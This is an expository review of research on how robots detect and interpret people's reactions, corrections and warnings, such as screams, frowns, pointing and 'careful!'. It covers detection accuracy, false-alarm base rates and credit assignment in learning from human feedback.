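### People expect more of a competent robot

People can respond differently to the same error depending on how well the robot has performed so far. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. Participants could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they thought it was going wrong. Each watched 64 attempts. Without help, the good robot would have succeeded in 75% of attempts and the poor robot in 25%. The errors were harmless, and people corrected them by hand rather than by voice.

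People failed to correct 2.8% of the good robot's errors and 11.3% of the poor robot's. The researchers had expected people to trust the good robot and let more of its errors pass. People were also more likely to interrupt the good robot when it was about to succeed (9.8% of such attempts, against 2.0% for the poor robot).

People also waited longer before correcting the poor robot. When the arm took an efficient, direct route, they intervened with 14% of the route left for the good robot and only 5% for the poor one. A last-moment push is good enough when the robot is handling a coloured shape, but if it is handling hot coffee, someone who waits for 95% of the route may intervene too late.

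Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and are more patient with a poor one. Fatigue seems a less likely explanation, even though the poor robot needed 48 corrections from each person and the good robot only 16. People missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, and fatigue would produce the opposite pattern.

The study also varied how easy the arm's motion was to read. A legible motion exaggerates its direction early on, so onlookers can quickly tell where the arm is going. An illegible one starts towards the wrong hole. People corrected the good robot earlier only when its motion was direct or legible. Readability had no significant effect on how many corrections people missed or made needlessly, but each of the six groups had ten people, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

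### Do more severe errors draw stronger reactions?

If people react more strongly to more severe errors, experiments with laundry and coffee capsules produce weaker signals than real danger would. Few experiments have varied severity, and those that did mostly measured people's opinions rather than their reactions.

Morales Garza (2018), in *Failure Is an Option*, came closest to testing reactions to danger. Each of 64 people stood across a table from a Baxter robot and watched it pack groceries. The robot either threw a foam potato past the person's left shoulder or, as a milder threat, swung a cereal box close to them. It also damaged the shopping by either knocking the whole bag to the floor or crushing a packet of crisps. Morales Garza chose a robot that would not put anyone in real danger, so the threats were only apparent.

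During the threatening failure, 53 of the 64 people moved away from the robot. This is good evidence that people produce a visible implicit signal when a robot seems about to hurt them. Morales Garza left a detailed comparison of the video recordings to future work, so this result does not show whether a worse threat produces a stronger signal.

In the questionnaires, people who had seen the more severe failure, the potato flying past, did not report feeling significantly more unsafe or threatened than those who had seen the cereal box swing. Morales Garza suggests that both failures were alarming enough to have similar effects, or that some people excused the robot as they would a small child. The study could also have missed a real difference, because it had only 64 people spread over 16 combinations of conditions. Damage to the shopping had a clearer effect, with trust on a ten-point scale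 averaging 4.9 if the robot had knocked the bag to the floor and 5.9 if it had crushed the crisps.

Earlier failures also made people less willing to help. In *Interaction needs and opportunities for failing robots* (Morales, Carter and colleagues, 2019), each person saw the robot struggle to pick up a box. About 81% helped if this was the first failure they saw, but only 60% helped if they had already seen the damage and the threat. People who have backed away from a robot and no longer want to help it may also be less willing to teach it, though the experiment did not test that.

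How severe a robot's mistake seems depends heavily on where the person is standing. In a study by Adubor, St. John and Steinfeld (2017), participants rated falling drinking glasses as more severe than a falling laptop, apparently because broken glass near them could cut them. The researchers had expected the ratings to follow the cost of the damage. The study collected ratings, not live reactions, but if reactions follow the same pattern, an adult standing next to a tilting mug may cry out, while an adult across the room may say much less, even if the mug is over an expensive laptop. The study does not show how strongly people react when the person at risk is their child.

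Morales and colleagues note that researchers know little about how people react when a robot actually damages property or injures someone.

### Why silence is not approval

Some methods for learning from corrections treat the absence of a correction as a sign that the robot acted correctly. But people have many reasons to stay silent. They may not have seen the error, or not have known that it was one. They may also have seen it and decided to wait, or given up on the robot.

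Some people show little reaction when a robot makes a mistake. When the robot arm dropped the box of pasta, all 23 participants later said they had noticed the error, but two had not visibly reacted. Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016) found the same when they studied harmless robot errors in *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration*. Eleven people taught a small humanoid robot to dance the Hokey Pokey, and the robot sometimes added or skipped moves. Three of the eleven showed hardly any of the expressions and gestures the researchers were looking for, even when they had identified the robot's mistakes.

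The same study shows that a person's visible reaction may not match what they say next. After each attempt, the robot asked whether it had danced correctly. One participant frowned, sighed, closed their eyes, looked away and frowned again, then answered "affirmative". Participants frowned about two and a half times as often during incorrect attempts as during correct ones, but they also smiled about twice as often. Some paid less attention once the robot had made a mistake. One looked away throughout a sequence that the robot got right, so that person's silence was not evidence of how well it had danced.

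How much silence is worth depends on two rates: how often people fail to correct an error (m), and how often they correct something that was fine (u). By Bayes' rule, silence multiplies the odds that the robot has failed by m / (1 − u). The figures from Wang and colleagues give a worked example:

- Poor robot: The odds of failure before anyone reacts are 3 to 1. Silence multiplies them by 0.113 / 0.980, or about 0.12, which leaves a 26% chance that the robot has failed.
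- Good robot: The odds begin at 1 to 3. Silence multiplies them by 0.028 / 0.902, or about 0.03, which leaves a 1% chance.

Wang and colleagues report that 4% of the poor robot's uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with 7% of the good robot's, but these figures are hard to reconcile with their own rates of missed corrections. Going by those rates, people's silence is good evidence of success only when the robot is already reliable. A robot still learning to avoid hazards is like the poor one, and if it took silence as approval, about a quarter of the behaviour it adopted would be wrong.

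Even that is optimistic for a home. These participants had agreed to supervise the robot, expected a bonus for its successes and had nothing else to do. A parent who is cooking will miss far more than 11% of errors. If the parent is out of the house, m is 1 and u is 0, so silence multiplies the odds by 1, which leaves them unchanged. If the robot then carries coffee over the laptop all afternoon, the lack of complaints is no evidence that the route is safe.

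## Can robots recognise these signals reliably?

A robot monitoring people for warnings can miss one, notice it too late, or raise a false alarm by detecting danger or error when there was none. Reducing one of these failures often increases another. A robot that treats every frown as a warning will miss few real warnings but stop constantly. Waiting for more evidence would make it stop less often, but later.

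Researchers have tested recognition on robot errors, videos of accidents, acted screams and posed gestures. None of the tests below involved people in danger from a robot.

### A robot that asks whether something is wrong

Most studies in this field analyse recordings after the event. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang describe a robot arm that detects its own errors from the user's reactions as it works. Two cameras film the user and a microphone records speech.

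Software measures the user's facial action units, which are coded movements of single facial muscles or muscle groups. At each moment, a classifier classifies the expression by whether it looks like a response to an error. The system flags a possible error if the expression is classified that way for more than half of a four-second window, so a half-second grimace is too short to trigger it by itself.

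Speech is handled differently from the other signals. A speech recogniser turns it into text, and GPT-4, a large language model, sorts each utterance into one of five types: an instruction, an explicit error report, an answer to the robot's question, a reaction to a possible error, or something irrelevant. If the user says the robot has put the nuts in the wrong box, the system classes this as an error report, and the robot immediately starts correcting the error. The system classes "You missed it" as a reaction, so it treats the error as only a possibility. Because the language model receives only text, it cannot tell a calm "careful" from a terrified one, and a gasp may produce no text.

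After a possible error, the system goes through four steps:

1. It checks whether the arm was moving at the time or had moved within the previous three seconds. If not, it ignores the reaction.
2. It pauses the arm.
3. It asks the user a yes-or-no question, such as "Is everything going according to plan?"
4. If the user confirms a problem, the robot apologises and carries out a recovery that the researchers programmed in advance. If the user says nothing is wrong, the system temporarily raises the threshold for flagging facial expressions.

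The three-second check works for a dropped pipe, but it would discard many late reactions. In the hallway study by Stiber and colleagues, people took nearly 19 seconds on average to react to the coffee robot's errors. The check would also discard the reaction of an adult who walks in and finds a hot pan that the robot left on the edge of a table a minute earlier.

Only the threshold adapts, and it gradually returns to its original level. The robot does not learn to avoid the error, so it could repeat it the next day and need the same reaction from the user. The adjustment also makes the system less sensitive for a while after a false alarm, so it is more likely to miss a real error during that time.

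Stiber, Taylor and Huang tested the system with 28 people. Half used the full version, and the other half used the same robot relying only on explicit reports. Participants first built a small bench from pipes that the arm fetched, then told the arm how to pack objects into boxes. In each task the researchers programmed two errors, such as fetching the wrong pipe or pausing for seven seconds with a pair of earbuds. None of the errors put anyone at risk.

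| | Assembly | Packing |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected, reports only | 100% | 91.7% |
| Errors detected, full system | 100% | 100% |
| Average delay, reports only | 11.22 s | 6.74 s |
| Average delay, full system | 8.98 s | 4.78 s |
| Share the full system caught from implicit signals | 38.5% | 53.8% |

The full system caught every error that participants said they had noticed, but often because they reported the error to it. In the assembly task, more than 60% of its detections came from explicit reports. The result excludes errors that nobody noticed, although unnoticed hazards may be the most dangerous.

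The full system was about two seconds faster in both tasks, partly because its users reported errors sooner than users of the reports-only version (after 9.77 instead of 11.22 seconds in assembly, and 4.04 instead of 6.74 in packing). A robot that asks how things are going may encourage people to speak up. In packing, explicit reports to the full system were on average slightly quicker than its detection of errors from implicit signals (5.44 seconds), though that difference may be due to chance.

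The packing task provides the best evidence that the method works beyond its training data. The researchers had trained the facial classifier on reactions to a different assembly task, with no examples of packing, yet it produced 85.7% of the implicit detections during packing. However, that percentage is based on few events, because the task involved 14 people with two planned errors each.

A delay of five to nine seconds is acceptable when a robot has picked up the wrong pipe, but too long when a mug is already tipping. The measured delay also ends when the system first detects a reaction or report, so it excludes the time the user takes to answer the robot's question. The researchers do not report how many of the robot's questions were unnecessary, so the trial does not establish a false alarm rate.

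### Mistakes that do not show on the face

Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, had much less success with conversation. Forty people each had six conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. The robot followed a script in which it sometimes interrupted, gave too much or too little information, or made an irrelevant remark. These errors were also harmless. After each reply to the robot, participants pressed a button to show whether they thought it had made a mistake, so the researchers did not have to assume that people had noticed every scripted mistake.

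The researchers divided the recordings into 2,600 exchanges, 27.2% of which users had marked as mistakes. For each exchange, software selected the three moments when the face moved most, and a neural network used these to predict whether the user had perceived a mistake. The researchers tested the network on people whose recordings were not used to train it.

They evaluated the network by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen mistake higher than a randomly chosen exchange without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Their best model had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing.

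Two further tests suggest that the poor results came more from the faces than from the method. In the first, the researchers trained the same kind of network on 139 short internet clips of people who looked either plainly confused or neutral. It scored 0.78, which shows that it can recognise confusion when the expression is obvious, although it was tested on only about 28 clips.

In the second, 17 people watched 20 of the recipe exchanges without sound. They recognised 50% of the mistakes and correctly judged 59% of the other exchanges to be free of mistakes, for an overall accuracy of 56%. They agreed with one another no more than expected by chance. Only six of the 20 exchanges contained a mistake, so a rater who always answered "no mistake" would have scored 70%, the same as the best rater.

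Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often perceive a robot's mistake without showing it. Their software also lost some information. In a separate check, it found only 30 of the 49 facial movements that people had marked as important. But that loss cannot explain why the human raters did so badly, because they watched each exchange in full.

### Why the two studies disagree

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two systems had different information. The robot arm could use speech, explicit reports and a record of its own movements, while the recipe classifier had only silent video of faces. From implicit signals alone, the arm detected 38.5% of errors in one task and 53.8% in the other, which is close to the half of errors that human raters found in the silent clips. The comparison is rough, because the arm did not need to detect an error from a reaction when the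 user reported it first.

The tasks also gave people different reasons to react. Someone building a bench cannot continue with the wrong pipe, but an irrelevant remark about a recipe has no consequences. Janssens and colleagues add that their participants probably expected mistakes, had a button for reporting them, and were talking to a robot that never responded to their expressions. Any of these factors might have discouraged people from showing what they thought, though the study did not test them separately.

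Recognition may also depend on the kind of mistake. Janssens and colleagues describe an earlier system by Trung and colleagues that analysed people's head and shoulder movements while a small humanoid guided them through a LEGO task. It reached an AUC of up to 0.66 and recognised technical failures better than breaches of social norms. Batra and colleagues also point out that conversations about trip planning differ substantially from urgent physical work.

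The recipe study is therefore a better guide to mild hazards than to serious ones. Someone may notice a glass of juice passing near a phone without reacting, but the study does not show that a robot would miss an adult's reaction to hot coffee tipping towards a child. Most people visibly backed away when a Baxter robot seemed to threaten them, and a frightened parent has even more reason to react.

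### Unfamiliar people

A household robot will meet guests whose reactions it has never recorded. In the ERR@HRI 2.0 competition, Cao and colleagues tested detectors on new people by reserving all recordings of five users for the final test. The errors to be detected were conversational, as in the recipe study.

To protect privacy, the organisers gave the teams 581 measurements of the face, the head, the sound of the voice and the transcribed words instead of the recordings. The organisers also built a baseline detector using a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees. The detector examined three seconds at a time, moving forward half a second at each step.

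The baseline caught 39.5% of errors and raised 163 false alarms when errors were judged against the robot's design. When they were judged by whether the user tried to correct the robot, it caught 29.0% and raised 97 false alarms. The published scores imply that it found 34 of 86 errors by the first measure and 9 of 31 by the second, so about 17% and 8% of its alarms were correct. If the 20 test sessions were of average length, 163 false alarms is nearly one a minute.

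The second of these detectors was nevertheless 97% accurate when the organisers scored each three-second window separately. But only 3.3% of windows contained an error by the user standard, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been about as accurate. Two teams outperformed the baseline.

The next competition, described in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), made the task more realistic by supplying raw video from online participants' webcams, with varied lighting and camera angles. In one part, 45 people had watched videos of robots and humans, most of which showed a failure. Detectors had to tell from a person's face whether the video they were watching showed a failure. The organisers' baseline detector was barely better than chance on people who were not in its training data. It labelled nearly everything a failure, because 87% of the training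 examples were failures.

The other part tested anticipation, which a robot would need to stop before the coffee spills. In this part, 29 people watched videos that ended just before the outcome and predicted whether things would go well or badly. The baseline classified which outcome each person had predicted from about two seconds of footage of their face, with an AUC of 0.564. Three teams entered the competition, and each beat the baseline in at least one part. All the participants were watching a screen, so none needed to warn anybody.

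A robot may recognise these signals more reliably once it knows the people it lives with. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people watching ten videos of robots failing, ten of humans failing and ten with no failure. In one video, a robot fell over while playing football. Each viewer wore a neckband with two infrared cameras pointing up at the chin and cheeks, and an ordinary camera filmed the face from the front.

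On unfamiliar people, the best detector was right 65.8% of the time with the neckband and 60.6% with facial measurements from the ordinary camera. When the researchers trained detectors on 5% of a person's own data, about 15 seconds of recording, the figures rose to 84.7% and 78.8%.

The improvement is probably smaller in practice. The researchers drew the 5% at random from the viewing session they also used for testing, so a training example could come from almost the same moment as a test example. In a home, the robot would have to apply what it learned from one incident to a different one weeks later. Wearers also had to spend about five minutes copying facial expressions to calibrate the neckband, large earrings disrupted the picture, and few guests would agree to put one on.

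### Screams, urgent speech and raised palms

Screams should be easier to detect than subtle expressions because they are loud and sound different from speech. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (Sharma, Ahuja and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app that listens all day for screaming and crying. Its classifiers are simple by current standards and the battery tests used phones from 2011 and 2013, but the experiments show clearly how background noise and daily life affect detection.

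The app divides sound into two-second samples. A first filter separates distress from ordinary speech, and a second separates it from background noise such as traffic, television and kitchen appliances. The researchers took their examples of distress from the internet, films, television and student actors, and mixed them with background sounds at different levels:

| Distress sound compared with background | Distress detected | False alarms (% of other samples) |
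|---|---|---|
| No background added | 96.3% | 1.3% |
| 40 decibels louder | 95.0% | 1.0% |
| 20 decibels louder | 79.3% | 1.4% |
| 10 decibels louder | 50.8% | 1.3% |

In the noisiest condition, more sensitive settings raised detection to 79.6% but also raised false alarms to 5.7%. A robot listening for a scream over a vacuum cleaner would face the same trade-off between missed screams and false alarms.

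Sixteen volunteers then recorded about 250 hours of daily life. The recordings contained no real screams, so they tested only for false alarms. The app merged alarms that came close together, and among volunteers with more than ten hours of recordings, it sent out a false alarm every 2.5 to 3 hours on average. For one volunteer, whose music and television kept triggering the app, merging reduced nearly 1,200 alarms to 11.

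Merging could also hide an emergency. After one alarm, the app sends no more until it has detected no distress for 30 or 60 minutes, depending on the setting. If a scream on television triggers it, a real scream ten minutes later will go unreported. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the app cannot tell a happy scream from a distressed one and would certainly raise false alarms at a children's playground.

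Spoken calls for help cause similar trouble. *Noise-Agnostic Multitask Whisper Training* (2025) reports that a detector gave substantially more false alarms when it moved into real-world use, because the microphones and surroundings were different. Training the speech recogniser to classify background noise as well reduced the false alarms significantly.

A robot that recognises a voice correctly may still be unable to respond at once, because many modern robot policies plan a short sequence of movements and carry it out without taking in anything new. *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called HEAR that keeps a running memory of recent sound, so that a brief noise can still affect the next plan. In simulation, HEAR succeeded in 81% of trials across seven tasks. One task depended on the prosody of a spoken reply and another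 on a spoken interruption, but neither involved a robot error or an unsafe event.

On a real arm, HEAR had a gap of about 2.3 seconds in which a new sound could not change what the arm was doing. A robot with this design could recognise "careful!" correctly and still keep moving for about two seconds, unless a separate stop mechanism overrode its plan.

A raised palm is a simpler signal, and cameras recognise it well in good conditions. *Towards Senior-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a robot dog that responds to a small set of hand gestures, including an open palm. In tests, it recognised 24 of 25 gestures in bright light and 21 of 25 in dim light. The system's developer made all the gestures, so the tests give little evidence of how well the robot would recognise other people's.

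Distance also limits recognition. *GestLLM* (2025) compares two ways for a robot arm to recognise unusual gestures, such as the Vulcan salute from *Star Trek*. A system built on hand-tracking software remained accurate up to about 4 metres, the limit of its tracking. GPT-4o, a general model that can interpret images, became unreliable beyond 2 to 2.5 metres, with accuracy between 20% and 50%. In a large living room, an adult by the door could be out of range of both.

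Robots can reduce false alarms from gestures by waiting for repeated evidence. In *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026), a robot that follows a person stops for an open hand only after classifying the gesture the same way five times in a row. If each image had an independent 10% chance of being misread, five misreadings in a row would happen once in 100,000 tries. In practice the errors are not independent, since a person reaching for a high shelf may show the camera an open hand in every image.

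All three gesture systems were designed to recognise deliberate signals. An adult lunging to protect a child may throw out an arm in a way that matches no gesture in the training data.

### Why most alarms would be false

Unsafe events are rare, so even an apparently accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one time window in 1,000 contains an unsafe event. The detector raises an alarm in 90% of those windows and in 2% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is:

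(0.90 × 0.001) / (0.90 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.043

Of 100,000 windows, 100 would contain an unsafe event, and the detector would catch 90 of these events. It would also raise 1,998 false alarms in the other 99,900 windows, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real.

These invented figures assume a detector far more accurate than any of the systems that read unfamiliar people's faces. They also assume an unrealistically high rate of unsafe events. If each window lasts two seconds, one unsafe event per 1,000 windows means one every 33 minutes, which is too often for any family to keep the robot. If the robot instead caused one unsafe event in 60 hours of operation, the same detector would raise about 2,400 false alarms for every real one.

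Reducing false alarms would help far more than catching more of the unsafe events. In the original example, cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise the share of alarms that are real from 4.3% to 47%, while catching all 100 unsafe events would raise it only to 4.8%.

Context can help too. If the robot listened for warnings only while it was carrying something hot or moving near a child, a larger share of the windows would contain an unsafe event. If one window in 100 did, about 31% of alarms would be real. The robot arm's three-second check is a basic version of this idea. But with any such filter, the robot will ignore warnings about hazards its designers did not think of.

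The calculation assumes that false alarms are spread evenly over time, but in the phone recordings they come in clusters, for instance while a television is on. A family would therefore have fewer separate interruptions than the raw count suggests.

### What a confirming question gains and costs

Robots can filter out many of these false alarms by asking people to confirm them. Suppose the robot asks about all 2,088 alarms in the example and people answer correctly 95% of the time. They would confirm about 86 of the 90 real alarms and wrongly confirm about 100 of the 1,998 false ones. About 46% of the confirmed alarms would be real, compared with 4% of all alarms. A robot that updated its behaviour only after confirmation would learn from far fewer false alarms.

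The robot would also interrupt people often, asking about 22 unnecessary questions for every useful one. With two-second windows, it would ask a question every minute and a half, and people would soon ignore it or switch it off. The participants who worked with the robot arm liked its questions, and one said they made it feel like a teammate. But their whole visit lasted about 50 minutes, and their robot made errors often enough for the questions to seem reasonable.

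Asking people questions also takes time. Sharma and colleagues planned for friends to check the phone app's alarms, and found that the first reply to a post in Facebook communities with a few hundred members or fewer typically took about 15 minutes. Someone standing next to the robot can answer much faster, but the robot should still pause before asking, and the pause must itself be safe. When someone explicitly says "stop", the robot should stop without asking whether they mean it.

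People may also give the wrong answer. Stiber, Taylor and Huang never mentioned errors in the questions, to avoid making the robot seem unreliable, so someone could politely answer "yes" even after an error. One participant felt uncomfortable telling the robot that it had done something wrong, and one person in the dance-teaching study approved an attempt after frowning at it. With the robot arm, such an answer would cancel a correct detection and make the system less sensitive to the next facial reaction.

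However, a question can bring out information that people would otherwise not give. One participant doubted that the robot could fix an error and had not planned to report it, but did so when the robot asked. Others answered with more than a yes or no, such as "That should have went in the food box not the office box". These explanations identified both the mistake and the correct action, but the system did not use them to change its later behaviour.

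## How does a robot work out what a warning refers to, and whether to believe it?

A robot that has detected a warning still has to work out what the person objected to. Suppose the adult in the living room calls out only "careful!" In the previous two seconds, the robot has sped up, approached the laptop, carried the mug over it and begun to turn away. The adult could mean any of these actions, or something the robot is about to do.

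The robot then has to decide how much to trust the adult. Researchers have studied these problems mostly with video games, simulators and calm instructions. None of the experiments below tested people's warnings about a robot that could hurt them.

### Working backwards from a reaction

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method of learning from human feedback. A person watches a program act and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program learns to predict the feedback each action would receive in each situation, then chooses the action with the best predicted feedback.

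Because people take time to react, feedback often arrives when the program is already doing something else. Knox and Stone assume that each key press refers to a single recent action, and they calculate how likely each action is to be the one. They start from a curve, f(x), that describes how likely a person is to react x seconds after an event. The credit for an action that took place between t₁ and t₂ seconds before the feedback is the area under that part of the curve:

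c = ∫ f(x) dx, from t₁ to t₂

The credits for all recent actions add up to 1. Knox and Stone's example is a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 0.28 seconds, a curve that rises quickly and falls more slowly. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, chose this shape because it resembles measurements of how long people take to search a display and press a button. TAMER gives no credit to the last 0.2 seconds, because people cannot react that fast.

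Suppose the coffee robot uses this curve, shifted to begin at 0.2 seconds, and takes a new action every half-second. When the adult calls out, the credits are:

| What the robot was doing | Seconds before the warning | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Turning away from the laptop | 0–0.5 | 29% |
| Carrying the mug over the laptop | 0.5–1.0 | 49% |
| Approaching the laptop | 1.0–1.5 | 17% |
| Speeding up | 1.5–2.0 | 4% |
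| Anything earlier | more than 2.0 | 1% |

If the warning counts as −1, and the robot has no earlier feedback and makes the largest simple update, its prediction falls by 0.49 for carrying the mug over the laptop and by 0.29 for turning away, even though turning away was the right action. Further warnings would help to correct this, because the mug would be over the laptop each time while the robot's other actions varied, but the robot would need several near misses to learn the difference.

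The method fails if the adult is slow to react. If the mug crossed the laptop 3 to 3.5 seconds before the warning, the crossing gets less than 0.1% of the credit, and about 95% goes to whatever the robot did in the 1.5 seconds before the warning. *Deep TAMER* (2017), a later version, compared the gamma curve with a flat window from 0.28 to 4 seconds. The flat window would give the crossing about 13% of the credit, but it would give the same share to nearly every other half-second in the window. Neither would help with reactions as slow as those to the coffee robot in the hallway.

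Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two computer games. Nine people trained programs to play Tetris, and by the third game these programs cleared about 66 lines per game. None of the self-taught programs in the comparison cleared more than five by then, although the best reached hundreds of thousands after thousands of games. Tetris is slow enough for a trainer to judge each move separately, so it did not test the credit calculation. The second game, in which a simulated car tried to climb a hill, did test it because the car took a new action about every 0.15 seconds. For this game, they used a flat window from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. That window is reasonable for trainers who are watching a screen with their fingers on the keys, but it is much too short for a parent who is cooking.

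TAMER does avoid one mistake. It learns nothing from silence, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

### What a late intervention teaches

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured how much less well a robot learns when an expert who corrects it by taking over its controls reacts slowly. In their example, a robot drifts off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes over just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid the tree but may not learn to avoid drifting.

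The researchers trained a simulated humanoid on equal amounts of data from prompt, average and late interventions, with a computer program as the expert. The humanoid scored 4,165 when trained on prompt interventions, 3,714 on average ones and 3,343 on late ones. Its runs also ended early about three times as often when it was trained on late interventions as on prompt ones.

Treating everything the robot did shortly before an intervention as bad worked poorly, because many of those actions were fine. Zhu and colleagues instead asked the expert afterwards to rate how late each intervention had been, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened or could no longer be prevented. Their method then compares stretches of driving that led to an intervention with stretches that did not, and learns a penalty for each action so that the total is higher for the stretches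 that led to an intervention. An action that is common in both gets a small penalty, because it cannot explain the difference.

People supervised the simulated cars in three driving tasks. On the highway, cars trained with the new method crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, against 83–100% for the other methods. The improvement was smaller at a roundabout (24% against 30–40%) and at a junction (40% against 44–46%). When the researchers replaced the experts' own judgements of how late they had stepped in with a rough label set in advance, the highway figure rose to 58%. So it may be worth asking a person when things started to go wrong, as well as what went wrong. But the highway cars learned from more than 2,200 interventions, far more than a family would tolerate having to make.

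### Warnings about what the robot is going to do

A useful warning often comes before the mistake. The adult may shout as the robot lifts the mug because the robot is obviously going to carry it over the laptop. If the robot attributes the warning only to past actions, it will learn not to lift mugs.

Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a dog that stares at a cupcake. Its owner doesn't mind the staring but shouts "No!" to stop the dog from eating the cupcake. They also describe an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which people trained a program in a virtual kitchen. When the program faced an empty bowl or tray, 15 of 18 people rewarded it for that object before it had ever handled one. Many were encouraging what they expected it to do next.

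Unlike an onlooker, a robot can check a warning against its own plan. If it hears "careful!" and the next two seconds of its route pass over a laptop, it can treat that part of the route as a possible reason for the warning. But Knox and colleagues found no obvious rule for deciding how much of a warning to attribute to past actions and how much to planned ones. They suggest that the person's behaviour may offer clues. For example, the adult might be pointing at a place the mug has not reached.

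### Feedback from people with something else to do

The trainers in the TAMER experiments did nothing but give feedback. Kate Candon, a researcher at Yale University, studies people who are busy working on a task with a robot. In Robohub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), she describes recording people's faces as they played a version of the video game Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner. One player suddenly looked confused and upset because an alien had just hit her spaceship and she had lost a life for the first time. Her expression could have been mistaken for criticism of the partner.

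A reaction-delay curve cannot correct this error, because the person was not reacting to any of the robot's actions. The robot also needs to know what else has just happened to the person. If the adult in the living room gasps as a phone slips from their hand, the robot should consider whether the phone caused the gasp before deciding that its own route did. *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026) reports that models predicted people's preferences more accurately when they included this kind of context.

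Busy people also give little deliberate feedback. In a laboratory version of the game, a small humanoid robot sat beside the player, who could press buttons to praise or criticise it. Players concentrated on the game and seldom pressed them. Candon therefore had the robot remind players to give feedback, either before or after it tried something new. Some reminders said feedback would make the robot a better teammate, and others said it would make "us" a better team. The "us" wording did not produce more feedback, but players felt the feedback they gave was more helpful.

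Candon has since combined deliberate feedback with evidence from people's actions. If someone puts aside an object that the robot has just handed them, it was probably the wrong object for that moment. She developed the method with a pizza-making task, in which the robot learns preferences such as whether the cheese goes on top. These studies dealt with games and preferences, whereas a parent who sees hot coffee near a child would probably stop whatever they were doing to react. But the parent might then be too busy with the child to explain.

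### Working out where "there" is

If the adult says "not there!" and points, the robot has to combine the words with the gesture, because each is ambiguous alone. "There" could mean anywhere, and a line from a fingertip may pass close to a laptop, a rug and a child. Even people find this difficult. In *Beyond Language* (2026), a set of tests that pair a pointing hand with vague phrases such as "this object", human scores on one task ranged from about 0.63 to 0.88.

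Lu, Xiao and Hsu (2026), in *MIGU*, describe a robot system that treats words and pointing as two sources of uncertain evidence. It works in three steps:

1. A camera measures the direction of the index finger. For each point in the room, the system calculates how likely a person who meant that point would be to hold their finger that way. It allows for errors in measuring the hand and in people's own sense of space, typically about 2.5 degrees in direction and 4% in distance.
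2. A vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text together, examines the scene and the words. It lists the objects or areas the person might mean and gives each a confidence score.
3. The system multiplies the two results for each candidate and rescales them so that they add up to 1.

For example, suppose the words fit a laptop and a rug equally well, but the finger's direction is four times as likely if the person means the laptop as it is if they mean the rug. The laptop then has a probability of 80%.

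In 100 real scenes, the system identified the right target 83% of the time, compared with 51% from pointing alone and 46% from words alone. The right target was among its top two candidates in 95% of scenes, so one good question could settle many of the remaining cases.

These were ordinary requests, such as fetching a bottle, and people made them calmly from no more than 3 metres away. The system accepts a pointing gesture only if the fingertip stays nearly still for three observations in a row, so it might ignore an arm that someone flings out in alarm. It also assumes a typical distance between eye and hand and does not track the person's gaze. In the near miss in the dance studio, though, the onlookers' gaze would have shown the robot only that its arm was the problem, not what the arm was about to hit.

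The word "not" makes pointing harder to interpret. Someone who asks for a bottle points at the bottle, but someone giving a warning may point at the hazard, the person in danger or the place where the robot should go instead. *DeicticVLA* (2026) builds words such as "this" and "there" directly into the policy that moves the robot. Its users click on an image to indicate the target, so the robot does not have to work out where a person's arm is pointing.

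### Whose left?

A person might shout "left!" instead of pointing. *Walk Along* (Zhang, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this can go wrong. At Delft University of Technology, 218 people guided Spot, a four-legged robot, around a course with many right-angled turns. They used voice commands in two trials and hand gestures in two, walking with the robot in one trial of each pair and standing still in the other. The commands were "walk forward", "rotate left" and "rotate right", with left and right defined from the robot's point of view. The study tested routine steering and included no deliberate robot errors or unsafe events.

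People who gestured while standing still confused left and right 0.21 times per trial on average, compared with 0.03 times when they walked with the robot. Most of these mistakes happened when Spot was facing them, so its left was on their right. With voice commands, the averages were 0.14 standing and 0.12 walking, a difference that could be due to chance.

Facing the robot caused the most confusion, and a person is in that position when a robot comes towards them with hot coffee. The participants were also calm, and nearly all were students on a master's course in human-robot interaction. A frightened guest would probably do worse, so a robot that hears "left!" should check the word against what is on each side of it.

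Spot took about two seconds to recognise a voice command. The participants sometimes repeated a command because Spot had not responded at once, and Spot then carried it out twice. A learning robot could make a similar mistake by counting "careful! careful!" as two objections when the person repeated the warning because the robot was still moving.

### Four meanings of "careful!"

Even if the robot knows when the problem occurred and where the adult was pointing, it may not know what to change:

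| What the adult may be worried about | What the robot should do differently |
|---|---|
| The object: the mug is too full | Carry less coffee, or use a lid |
| The path: the mug is above the laptop | Take another route |
| The speed: the coffee is about to slop over | Move more slowly with hot drinks |
| The person at risk: the child could reach the mug | Keep hot drinks away from the child, wherever the child is |

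All four may be true at once, so the robot cannot rule any out by examining the scene. A wrong guess can also make things worse. If the adult was worried about the child and the robot learns to avoid the laptop, its new route may pass closer to the child.

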